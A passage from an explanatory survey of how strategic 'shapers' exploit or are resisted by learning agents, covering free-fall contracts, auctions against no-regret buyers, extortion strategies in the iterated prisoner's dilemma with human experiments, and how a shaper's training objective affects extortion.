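A shaper that alternates between 0 and 1 keeps p close to one half. If it draws each number from a fixed probability distribution, one number comes up more often, either by chance or because the distribution favors it. This moves p away from one half, and the shaper earns less. Alternating therefore earns the shaper more than any fixed strategy, so the learners are jointly manipulable.

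The example disproves a general guarantee but shows little harm. The proof establishes an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round, although the true advantage may be larger. The learners also match the alternating shaper about half the time, as they would if the shaper tossed a fair coin.

Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that do protect the group. The learners aim for outcomes in which they are in Nash equilibrium with one another, given the shaper's mix. In each round:

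1. Every learner calculates how far average play has drifted from the targets set so far.
2. Each of them computes the same Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game, in which an imaginary shaper tries to increase the drift and the learners have their real payoffs.
3. Each learner plays its own part of that equilibrium, and the equilibrium becomes the target for that round.

After T rounds, average play is within √(2/T) of the intended set of outcomes, or 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. The learners need to know one another's payoffs but not the shaper's, and they must agree in advance on how to choose among several equilibria. If a learner can tell from its payoffs that another has abandoned the procedure, it switches to an ordinary algorithm with no swap regret, which preserves its own guarantee but not the group's joint protection.

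Computing a Nash equilibrium in every round is impractical in large games, and Collina and colleagues prove that no efficient alternative works in general if, as computer scientists believe, no efficient method can find Nash equilibria in every game. Their proof uses a shaper whose payoff is whatever one of the learners could gain by changing its own action. This shaper earns nothing only if the learners are in equilibrium, so any algorithms that reliably kept its payoff at 0 would also compute Nash equilibria. Efficient algorithms can jointly protect learners in repeated single-item auctions, where the learners know that the seller wants revenue.

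## Auctions and contracts with a learning counterpart

Auctions and contracts have simple enough payoffs that we can compute exactly what a learner loses to a shaper. In most of the auctions below, the shaper is a seller and the learner is a buyer. In the contracts, the shaper is an employer (the "principal" in economics) who pays for results, and the learner is a worker (the "agent") who decides how hard to work.

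### Free items first, high prices later

Braverman and colleagues illustrate their result with a buyer whose value for the item changes from round to round. The value is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter, for an average of 1/2. A seller who posts one fixed price can earn at most 1/4 per round, either by charging 1/4 and selling every time, charging 1/2 and selling half the time, or charging 1 and selling a quarter of the time.

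Suppose the seller and the buyer meet for 1,200 rounds. For each value the buyer may have, it keeps a running total of what each bid would have earned so far if it had had that value in every round. The buyer is mean-based, so it nearly always places the bid with the highest total for its current value. The seller accepts only bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 0 costs nothing and wins nothing. A bid of 1 wins the item for free in the first 600 rounds and at a price of 1 in the last 600. The table gives the running total for a bid of 1.

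| Buyer's value | After 600 rounds | After 800 rounds | After 1,200 rounds | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 150 | 0 | −300 | Bids 1 until round 800, then 0 |
| 1/2 | 300 | 200 | 0 | Bids 1 throughout |
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 | Bids 1 throughout |

From round 601 to round 800, the buyer pays 1 every round, earning the seller 200. In the last 400 rounds, the buyer buys only when its value is 1/2 or 1, earning the seller another 200. The seller earns 400 in total, compared with 300 from the best fixed price. When the buyer's value is 1/2, it pays twice what the item is worth for half the game, because the free rounds left the bid of 1 with a positive total payoff.

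This scheme still misses some revenue because the buyer stops buying at its lowest value after round 800 and keeps a profit at its highest value. Braverman and colleagues fix both problems by adding more bids, each with its own cheap and expensive periods. They time the periods so that the buyer buys in every round and ends with almost no profit, whatever its value. The seller can then get as close as it likes to the full 600. It can set the whole schedule before the first round, and the same schedule works for any distribution of values.

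| Seller's strategy | Seller per round | Buyer per round | Joint payoff | Rounds with a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 50% |
| Fixed price of 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Free, then a price of 1 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.46 | 83% |
| Full extraction | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |

Full extraction leads to more trade than a fixed price of 1/2 or 1. A fixed price of 1/4 already sells in every round, so compared with that price, full extraction adds no trade and only moves the buyer's surplus of 0.25 to the seller. The simpler two-bid scheme gives the buyer the same surplus as a fixed price of 1/2, while the seller earns a third more.

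### Several buyers

A seller with one buyer can hand over the item every time without knowing how much the buyer values it, but a seller with several buyers has to find out who values it most, or some of the welfare is lost. Cai and colleagues designed an auction that does this in a long series of phases, with a separate bid for each possible value.

1. In the first half of a phase, the seller runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy in such an auction, so the bid meant for each value builds up the highest total.
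2. In the second half, the seller runs the same auction but adds a surcharge for the winner, which cancels the earlier gains.
3. By the end of the phase, the total for the current bid has fallen level with that of the bid meant for the next phase, and the buyers move on to that one.

Suppose the highest-value buyer always values the item at 0.8 and the runner-up at 0.5. In the first half of the phase, the highest-value buyer wins at a price of 0.5 and gains 0.3 per round. In the second half it pays 1.1 and loses 0.3 per round, so its average price over the whole phase is 0.8, its full value for the item.

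The first few phases only set up the totals, but with enough phases their cost is a small share of revenue. No seller could do better against no-regret buyers, since a buyer can always bid 0 and lose nothing. Cai and colleagues call their auction fairly impractical and don't offer it as a guide to practice.

### Buyers that never bid above their value

Both schemes depend on luring buyers into bidding more than the item is worth to them. In first-price auctions and search advertising auctions, such bids never help the buyer, so a sensible buyer may rule them out before it starts learning. Braverman and colleagues show that the seller's best strategy is then a minimum bid that falls over time, with winners paying what they bid.

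In the example, the seller requires at least 1/2 for the first 400 rounds and at least 1/4 afterwards. When the buyer's value is 1/4, it buys only after the minimum falls. When its value is 1/2, it pays 1/2 at first and then switches to 1/4. When its value is 1, it keeps paying 1/2 to the end, because a bid of 1/4 won nothing for the first 400 rounds and the total payoff from bidding 1/4 never exceeds that from bidding 1/2.

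The seller earns 350 over the 1,200 rounds and the buyer keeps 200. Both do better than under a fixed price of 1/2, which would have given the seller 300 and the buyer 150. The buyer does worse than under a fixed price of 1/4, which would have given each of them 300. If a value of 1/2 were slightly more common and a value of 1/4 slightly rarer, 1/2 would be the seller's single best fixed price. Braverman and colleagues left open whether a buyer ever benefits from being exploitable. Their example suggests that a buyer can, at least when it doesn't overbid.

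### Bidding rules that protect the buyer

In the two-bid scheme, the buyer with a value of 1/2 would have done better to bid as it does at a value of 1/4, because it would have stopped after round 800 with a total of 200 instead of letting the total fall to 0. Braverman and colleagues' protective algorithm makes this comparison, giving the buyer low regret towards the way it bids at each lower value as well as towards each fixed bid. A buyer with no such regret would not have gained by bidding as if its value were lower. A truthful auction must meet the same condition, and no truthful auction earns more from a single buyer than the best fixed price does.

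*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) later showed that ordinary algorithms can offer this protection if the buyer uses a single one to learn what share of its values should receive each bid. For example, the buyer might bid 0 for the lowest half of its values, 1/2 for the next quarter and 1 for the top quarter. The algorithm adjusts these shares by considering, for each bid, how the buyer's expected payoff would change if that bid's share were slightly larger. Multiplicative weights, which a seller can fully exploit when the buyer runs a separate copy for each value, becomes safe when used this way.

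The proof compares the seller's revenue in each round with that of a truthful auction constructed for that round. The learning algorithm's regret limits the total difference over the game. If all n buyers use the method over T rounds with K possible bids, the seller's extra revenue is at most on the order of n√(T log K), so the extra revenue per round approaches zero as T grows. This holds even if the seller changes the auction format every round, provided that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of 0 costs nothing.

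*Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) gives similar constructions for first-price auctions. One limits the seller's extra revenue to a constant over the whole game. Another works for a buyer that doesn't know the distribution of its own values.

The shaper in an auction can also be a rival bidder. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) studies two buyers with limited budgets in repeated second-price auctions. One buyer, the learner, bids a fraction of its value and adjusts that fraction after every round according to what it spent. If it planned to spend 0.10 per round and has just spent 0.30, it lowers the fraction slightly. Large advertising platforms use such rules to spread a budget over time.

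A shaper with a budget may do better by spending heavily in one part of the game and lightly in the other than by using any single strategy throughout, even if the learner adapts at once. Fikioris and colleagues therefore define a version of the Stackelberg value that allows for such phases, as a fairer benchmark for the shaper's payoff. They prove that the shaper can exceed it by at most an amount of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. Over a million auctions, that is about 10,000, up to a constant factor, or 1% of the number of rounds. The result requires that the learner's values, when not zero, are never tiny compared with the shaper's. Without that condition, the shaper can gain much more by exploiting periods when the learner is still adjusting.

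### A contract that stops paying

In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) study an employer who pays a worker a share of the reward whenever a project succeeds. Success is worth 1 to the employer. In their main example, the worker has three options.

| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
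| High | 1/2 | 1 |

Medium effort becomes worthwhile for the worker when its share of the reward reaches 1/3, and high effort when it reaches 2/3. Both shares give the employer an average of 1/3 per round, since it keeps 2/3 of the reward half the time or 1/3 of it every time. No other fixed share gives the employer more.

Over 1,200 rounds with a mean-based worker, the employer can do better by paying slightly over 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing afterwards. By round 600, medium and high effort both have running payoff totals of about 100. After that, high effort costs the worker 1/2 per round and medium effort only 1/6, so the worker switches to medium effort. The worker keeps working without pay until the total for medium effort falls to 0, which takes the remaining 600 rounds. The employer earns 200 in the first half and 300 in the second, while the worker earns 100 and then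 loses it. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract.

| Contract | Employer per round | Worker per round | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Always pay 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Pay 2/3 for half the rounds, then nothing | 5/12 | 0 | 5/12 |

The changing contract is a Pareto improvement over a fixed share of 1/3, because the employer gains 1/12 and the worker loses nothing. Compared with a fixed share of 2/3, the employer still gains 1/12, but the worker loses 1/6. The employer is indifferent between the two fixed contracts, so we can't tell from its incentives which one the worker would otherwise have had.

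A tiny change in the cost of high effort changes which fixed contract is best, and therefore how free fall compares with it. If high effort costs slightly more than 1/2, the best fixed contract gives the worker a share of 1/3, and free fall raises the joint payoff by about a quarter without making the worker worse off. If high effort costs slightly less than 1/2, the best fixed share is just under 2/3, and free fall takes nearly all of the worker's payoff of 1/6. The free-fall contract itself gives almost the same payoffs in both cases.

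Guruganesh and colleagues prove that when the employer pays the worker a share of the reward, its best option is a free-fall contract. While the worker keeps to one effort level, only the total pay matters, so the employer can move payments earlier without changing what the worker does. Early payments can make the worker indifferent between its current effort level and the next higher one, and a slightly larger payment then makes it work harder. Repeating this step moves all the pay to the start, which produces a free-fall contract. With more than two possible outcomes and more flexible contracts, free fall isn't always best. In one example, the best free-fall contract earns the employer at most 0.753 per round, while another changing contract earns at least 0.764.

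### When both sides gain

Guruganesh and colleagues also prove that free fall can leave both sides much better off than the best fixed contract does. Their example, slightly simplified here, has ten effort levels, each producing twice as much as the one below. Doing nothing costs and produces nothing. The third column gives the smallest share that makes each level worthwhile.

| Effort level | Value produced | Share needed | Worker's cost | Employer's payoff | Worker's payoff |
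|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3/4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7/8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023/1,024 | 1,018.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

The employer earns 1 whichever level it pays for, because each step up doubles the output and halves the share the employer keeps. A small bonus for the employer at level 1 makes paying for that level the employer's best fixed contract. The worker then gets 0, and the joint payoff is 1 instead of the 5.5 that level 10 would have produced.

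The employer's best free-fall contract pays the level 10 share for about 88% of the rounds and nothing for the rest. During the unpaid period, the worker slides from level 9 to level 3. Over the whole game, the employer averages about 4.1 per round and the worker averages 1, both more than under the best fixed contract.

Under a fixed contract, productive work is unprofitable for the employer, who has to pay nearly full value for every hour of it. With a mean-based worker, high pay at the start keeps some very productive work going after the pay stops. The employer also has a reason to stop before the worker's gains run out, because each unpaid round brings in 8 at level 3 but would bring in only 4 at level 2, less than the employer's average so far. The worker keeps whatever gains are left.

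The gain depends on the number of levels. By the same calculation, the employer's best free-fall contract with only four levels gives the employer about 1.9 and the worker nothing. With 100 levels, the employer gets about 47 and the worker 2.5. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the employer's gain grows in proportion to the number of levels and the worker's in proportion to its logarithm, so neither has an upper limit. They also show that the result survives small changes to the payoffs (formally, the set of such problems has positive measure).

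Whether free fall hurts the worker still depends on what the best fixed contract would have paid. If the small bonus had been at level 10, that contract would have paid the worker 4.5, and free fall would have left it 3.5 worse off. With the bonus at level 1, a worker with no swap regret would limit the employer to about 1 and earn about 0, so the more careful algorithm would leave both worse off.

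A mean-based buyer can lose all its surplus, while a mean-based worker may come out ahead. One reason is that the seller can charge more than the item is worth until the buyer's credit is gone, whereas the employer can't charge the worker. Once the employer stops paying, the worker loses credit only through the cost of its own effort.

### Not knowing when the relationship ends

The employer has to know roughly when the work will end. In the example with three effort levels, it planned for 1,200 rounds. If the relationship ends after round 600, the employer has earned 200, the same as under a fixed contract. If the relationship continues past round 1,200 with no pay, the worker stops working. The employer's total then stays at 500, which a fixed contract would also have earned by round 1,500.

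The employer could instead go back to paying a share of 1/3 (or slightly more) from round 1,200, which keeps the worker at medium effort. It would then stay 100 ahead of the fixed contract, but that lead would shrink relative to the fixed contract's earnings, from 25% after 1,200 rounds to 2.5% after 12,000.

To set up a second free fall, the employer has to rebuild the worker's credit. It could pay the full reward for 1,200 rounds, until high effort is again as attractive to the worker as medium effort. This costs the employer 400 compared with the fixed contract. It could then earn the 400 back by paying nothing for 2,400 rounds while the worker continues at medium effort. After 4,800 rounds the employer would be 100 ahead again, but it would have been behind for part of that time.

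Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They define a potential that measures how much extra profit the employer could still extract by letting the average share it has paid so far decline. To stay a constant percentage ahead of the best fixed contract, the employer has to keep using up this potential, which is limited because the average share can't fall below zero. If the employer knows only that the interaction will end between rounds T and γT, it can't guarantee a lead of ε once γ is large enough. The γ required is at most exponential in 1/ε, and in some problems it is much smaller. For any fixed γ, some lead remains possible if free fall works at all, but it may be tiny.

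The worker doesn't have this difficulty, because some algorithms keep regret low without knowing the end date. Uncertainty about the end date therefore protects a worker who would lose from free fall. It also makes the gains in the ten-level example harder for the employer to secure, and the worker's share of those gains depends on the employer using free fall.

### Advice instead of money

A shaper can also influence a learner by choosing what to reveal. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) prove that an informed sender facing a mean-based receiver can sometimes earn much more than its Stackelberg value.

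Suppose an adviser recommends investments to a client over 1,200 weeks, and one investment in four is good. The client can buy a large amount, a small amount or nothing.

| Purchase | Client's payoff if the investment is good | Client's payoff if it is bad | Adviser's commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| Small | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A client who knows how reliable the recommendations are buys a large amount if at least three quarters of them are good, and a small amount if at least half are. There are 300 good investments. An adviser with a fixed policy can recommend all of them plus 100 bad ones, and the client makes 400 large purchases. The adviser can instead add 300 bad ones, and the client makes 600 small purchases. Either policy earns 1,200 in commission.

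The adviser could instead be honest for 800 weeks and then recommend everything. In the honest period, the client makes 200 large purchases, all good. Over the next 100 weeks, three quarters of the recommendations are bad, but the client keeps making large purchases because its running total still favours them. For the last 300 weeks, it makes small purchases. The adviser earns 1,500. The client ends with 0, compared with 200 or 0 under the two fixed policies. The division is the same as in the first contract example, with reliability taking the place of pay.

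Lin and Chen show that a receiver can prevent this by having no swap regret for each signal it receives. The sender then can't exceed its Stackelberg value by more than an amount proportional to the receiver's average swap regret, even though it knows more than the receiver. It can fall short of that value by much more. If the average swap regret is 0.01, the excess is at most of order 0.01, but the shortfall can be of order 0.1, because the receiver might make a mistake that lowers its own payoff by 0.1 in a tenth of the rounds, and each mistake might lower the sender's payoff by far more than 0.1.

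This protection applies only to receivers without private information, so it doesn't cover an auction buyer, which alone knows its value in each round.

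## People and other learners that refuse unfair terms

An extortioner relies on its partner to accept any deal that is better than mutual defection. Naive learners accept because they consider only their own payoffs. People often refuse, and an extortioner whose partner withholds cooperation can earn less than it would have by asking for an equal share.

### Extortion against students

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program. Each side earned 30 cents a round if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the other side nothing. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program.

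Each student faced one of four fixed strategies. Two were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were *generous*, meaning they always cooperate after their partner cooperates and sometimes forgive a defection. Whenever the pair falls short of mutual cooperation, a generous strategy loses more than its partner does (three times as much in the stronger version), so it never earns more than its partner.

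With the usual payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −1, the two strategies with a factor of 3 compare as follows. The program's payoff comes first.

| Partner cooperates | Extortionate program | Generous program |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0, 0 | −0.29, 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.64, 0.21 | 0.36, 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.29, 0.43 | 1, 1 |

In both columns, the partner gains 0.43 by moving from no cooperation to full cooperation, so the incentive to cooperate is the same. At any given rate of cooperation, the extortioner earns 0.29 more than the generous program. The generous program earns more only if its partner cooperates at least 22 percentage points more often than the extortioner's partner does.

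In the experiment, students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs and 34.2% with the extortioners. The extortioners earned more than the students they faced but less than the generous programs (19.2 and 20.8 cents per round, compared with 23.5 and 23.7). Students earned about 13 cents per round against the stronger extortioner and 28 cents against the stronger generous program.

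In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program. Against the stronger extortioner, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a student 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

Hilbe and colleagues considered whether the students had too little time to learn that they benefited from cooperating. They found this explanation unconvincing because the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives. More than half of the students also said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

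But a habit of reciprocating may explain part of the result. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. The generous programs opened with cooperation and the extortioners with defection, so students who reciprocated would have cooperated more with the generous programs even if they never considered whether the split was fair. The extortion was also hard to notice, because it showed only in the pattern over many moves.

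### When extortion paid

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students and the two stronger programs. They varied the length of the game, and they told half the students that they were playing a fixed computer program and the other half only that they had a fixed opponent. Each of the eight combinations of program, game length and description had 32 students. Payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim.

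| Length of game | Students knew they faced a program | Students did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 500 rounds | Extortion earned more (2.94 against 2.26) | Generosity earned more |
| 60 rounds | No significant difference | Generosity earned more |

Extortion succeeded only when the game was long and the students knew their opponent was a program. Under those conditions, their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the final 60 rounds, the extortioner's average payoff was 3.13, higher than it would have been under mutual cooperation. When students played 500 rounds without knowing that the opponent was a program, their cooperation with the extortioner fell over time.

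The two studies agree about short games with an unidentified opponent. Wang and colleagues added a condition in which people had time to find the most profitable response and less reason to resist it. Their explanation is that people demand less fairness from a machine. But people who know the opponent is a fixed program also know that punishment can't change its behaviour, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. If people gave in because punishment was futile, they might still resist a program that they knew could learn.

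The extortioner's higher score left students with less. Each program enforces a fixed relation between its own score and the student's, which implies that students averaged about 1.65 with the extortioner and 2.75 with the generous program. Both groups of students still scored more than they would have under mutual defection.

### Why greedier terms can earn less

Press and Dyson assumed a fixed extortioner and an adapting partner. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles and asked which fixed strategies would make an adapting extortioner moderate its demands. They call a strategy *unbending* if an extortioner playing against it earns less whenever it raises its extortion factor, and if the extortioner's payoff doesn't depend on how sharply it reacts to each move. The second condition prevents the extortioner from recovering its losses by changing how sharply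 it reacts.

The generous strategy with a factor of 3 is unbending. The next table shows the payoffs when an extortioner plays against it and against a partner that always cooperates, with the extortioner's payoff first.

| Extortion factor | Partner always cooperates | Partner keeps to the generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (an equal split) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1.20, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.29, 0.43 | 0.75, 0.25 |
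| 10 | 1.43, 0.14 | 0.69, 0.07 |

The extortioner fixes the ratio of the two players' payoffs, and the generous partner fixes the ratio of their shortfalls from the mutual-cooperation payoff. Only one pair of payoffs satisfies both conditions. When the extortioner demands a larger payoff ratio, both players fall further below mutual cooperation. An extortioner that adjusts the ratio it demands to raise its own payoff will therefore lower that ratio toward 1, where its strategy becomes tit-for-tat.

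An unbending player is also a shaper, because it accepts a lower payoff now to change what the other player learns. At a factor of 3, it gets 0.25 when it could get 0.43 by always cooperating.

Some unbending strategies work only if the extortioner starts out fairly cooperative. A companion paper by Chen and Fu (2023), *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, gives an example. With the usual payoffs, this strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation, half the time after being exploited, one time in eight after mutual defection, and never after exploiting the other player. Suppose the adapting player never cooperates after a defection. If it initially answers cooperation with cooperation more than a third of the time, small improvements lead it to tit-for-tat, where it earns 1 per round. If it starts below a third, they lead it to constant defection,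 where it earns 0.4 per round and the unbending player loses 0.2. A learner that moves in small steps stays there, though one that could compare distant strategies would find the better outcome.

Whether a strategy is unbending can also depend on the game's payoffs. *Win-stay, lose-shift* cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects after the others. It is not normally unbending, but if a lone cooperator lost 3 instead of 1, an extortioner with a factor of 3 would average −0.52 against it, and the partner would average −0.17. The extortioner would still enforce its ratio, but would therefore lose about three times as much as its partner.

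### When refusal is worth its cost

Suppose a player refuses an extortioner's terms for a while by keeping to the generous strategy, and gives in if that fails. Each round of refusal lowers its payoff by about 0.18 compared with always cooperating. If the extortioner switches to an equal split, the player gains about 0.57 in every later round. The table shows how likely a concession must be for refusal to be worthwhile, treating each round's payoff as the long-run average.

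| Length of game | Rounds of refusal | Rounds left afterwards | Chance of concession needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 31% |
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 8% |
| 500, fixed extortioner | 100 | 400 | Refusal never pays |

A long relationship therefore makes refusal more attractive only if the extortioner adapts. Students who knew they faced a fixed program had no financial reason to hold out, however many rounds remained.

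Human extortioners can also be stubborn if something outside the game rewards them. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds. In one version, one player in each pair was offered a €10 bonus for earning at least 10% more than the partner. In another, either player could win the bonus. A control version had no bonus.

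Players cooperated 55% of the time without a bonus and 35% of the time in both versions with a bonus. Average earnings fell from 23 to 19 cents per round. Of the 18 players whose partners could not win the bonus, ten won it, often with play that resembled extortion. Their partners sometimes defected in protest, but these extortioners became less cooperative toward the end.

Players who appeared to be extorting earned less than the apparently generous players in the control version when there was no bonus, but more when there was one. At 19 cents a round, a game was worth about €9, so a player stood to lose less money from a partner's protest than they could gain from the bonus. Becks and Milinski identified the extortioners afterwards from the pattern of payoffs, and the groups were small, so the estimates of each strategy's earnings are less certain than the fall in cooperation.

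A refuser also has less leverage if the stronger player can replace them. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, stronger players could replace their partners, and 13 of the 29 extorted. The extorters averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other stronger players. Their partners averaged 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the others' partners. Because the stronger players chose whether to extort, the comparison may partly reflect differences between those who did and those who did not, but it shows none of the losses that the programs in Kiel and Hamburg suffered from extorting.

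*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse.

### Extortion among its own kind

Even if every partner gave in, extortion could fail in a population that copies successful strategies. As it spreads, extortioners meet each other more often, and two extortioners earn nothing from each other. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) worked out how far extortion can spread.

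With the usual payoffs, a population containing only unconditional cooperators and extortioners with an extortion factor of 3 settles at 40% extortioners. Everyone then earns an average payoff of about 0.77, compared with 1 in a population of cooperators. Players using tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift can invade this mixture.

Extortioners can still help cooperation get started. In a population that always defects, an extortioner earns 0 like everyone else, so extortion can spread by chance. Once defectors are rare, win-stay, lose-shift takes over if the population is large enough (more than four players for a factor of 3). In the simulations, extortioners lasted only in very small populations, where earning more than a neighbour matters more than earning a lot. With the parameters Hilbe and colleagues used, extortion lost its advantage in populations of more than about ten players.

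In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that all began with extortion. When players could use only strategies of Press and Dyson's type, the populations moved toward generosity and stayed there. A generous player never outscores its partner, but it earns the full payoff from mutual cooperation with others like it. When players could use any strategy that depends only on the previous round, populations still spent more than 100 times as long near the most durable generous strategies as expected by chance.

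However, Stewart and Plotkin proved that, when differences in payoff only weakly affect who gets copied, a generous strategy can resist every rival only if its payoff falls below the mutual-cooperation payoff by no more than about twice as much as its partner's does. The milder generous program in the German experiment, with a factor of 1.5, meets this condition in a large population. The stronger one, with a factor of 3, is too generous to meet it.

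These results depend on extortioners meeting each other. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated two separate populations, such as hosts and the symbionts that live in them, in which extortioners met only members of the other population. The symbionts evolved faster and gained at first by adjusting quickly to their hosts. In the long run, the hosts learned to extort and took more than 90% of the surplus. When both populations evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other.

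The slower side wins because the faster side keeps adapting to whatever terms it faces. In Chen and Fu's model, the unbending player also gains its advantage by changing more slowly than the extortioner. However, they found that it could adapt quickly and still enforce fairness if it stayed partly unbending. A learner that cannot slow its own adaptation is in the same position as the symbionts, and evolution within a single population does not protect it.

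### Learners with a concern for the split

Learners can reach fair terms without a preference for fairness. *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied two Q-learners in the ultimatum game, each playing both proposer and responder and maximising only its own rewards. Fair splits became common when the learners gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes the same condition as a low learning rate and a high value on the future. Neither learner was a shaper, so the finding doesn't show that patience would protect one of them from a player that planned around its learning.

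McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, designed a learning rule that accounts for how payoffs are divided between the two players. After each repeated game, the learner considers a slightly altered strategy. When the players' payoffs are close, it usually adopts the change if doing so would raise their joint payoff. When the payoffs are far apart, it usually adopts the change only if doing so would narrow the gap.

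In 100,000 simulations of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and random starting strategies, about 6% of runs ended in mutual cooperation when both learners cared only about their own payoffs. When one of the two used the new rule, most runs did. When both players start out defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the learner using the new rule begins to cooperate occasionally to raise the total. It can then make cooperation profitable for a selfish partner by making its own cooperation depend on the partner's moves.

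Against a fixed extortioner, by contrast, a learner concerned with the gap between the payoffs would withdraw cooperation, much as the German students did. At a factor of 3, the gap is always twice the learner's own payoff, so any change in the learner's strategy that narrows the gap also lowers its payoff. The learner would earn less unless the extortioner adapted.

McAvoy and colleagues also let players switch to whichever learning rule had earned more. Selfish learning won when players changed rules about as often as strategies. When they changed rules more slowly, the fairer rule displaced it in many games. The fairer rule probably does worse under fast switching because a fair learner makes concessions before its partner has adapted, so players compare payoffs before most of the gains arrive.

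## What the shaper is trained to maximise

A designer can change the shaper's objective without changing the game or the learner. Suppose training rewards the shaper for its own payoff plus λ times the learner's. A purely selfish shaper has λ = 0, and one that maximises the joint payoff has λ = 1.

### Where extortion stops paying

If the learner always cooperates and the shaper defects in a share q of the rounds, the shaper gets 1 + q and the learner gets 1 − 2q. The objective is therefore

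(1 + q) + λ(1 − 2q) = 1 + λ + q(1 − 2λ)

When λ is below 1/2, the shaper's objective rises with q, so the shaper defects as often as it can without losing the learner's cooperation. That is just under half the time, and it leaves the learner with barely more than 0. When λ is above 1/2, the best q is 0 and both get 1. The switch is abrupt, so a weight of 0.4 leaves the learner no better off than a weight of 0. An intermediate split such as (9/7, 3/7) is optimal only when λ is exactly 1/2, where every q scores the same.

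The threshold is the shaper's gain from defecting on a cooperative learner divided by the learner's loss, so it differs between games.

| Game | Shaper's gain | Learner's loss | Shaper cooperates if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, language-model payoffs | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Chicken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | −1 | 4 | −1/4 |

In the stag hunt, even a selfish shaper cooperates. In chicken, a shaper that maximises the joint payoff does equally well by swerving along with the learner or by making the learner swerve alone.

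The weight λ can also be too large. If λ is above 2, the shaper prefers being exploited to mutual cooperation, because its objective is −1 + 2λ when it cooperates and the learner defects, but only 1 + λ when both cooperate.

### Why a kinder shaper is a weaker teacher

In the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the learner does, the shaper raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers the learner's by 2 when it defects instead of cooperating. Defecting therefore changes the shaper's objective by 1 − 2λ, where λ is the weight on the learner's payoff. Once λ reaches 1/2, the shaper stops extorting, but it also has no immediate reason to punish a learner that defects. Above that weight, it can still teach cooperation, but only by accepting a lower score now for a higher one later.

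Two variants of the language-model experiment by Garcia Segura and colleagues illustrate this. The table gives the shaper's reward for each outcome.

| | Own payoff | Bonus for mutual cooperation | Sum of both payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the shaper defects | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the learner defects | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | Learner exploited | Mostly mutual cooperation | Shaper cooperates, learner defects |

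The last two columns differ only in rounds where the learner defects. In those rounds, defecting in return raised the shaper's reward from 0 to 1 with the bonus, but lowered it from 4 to 2 with the sum. When the shaper was trained on the sum, the pair ended up with a joint payoff of 4, rather than the 6 that mutual cooperation would have produced, probably because the shaper never learned to withhold cooperation.

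### Weights that the agents learn

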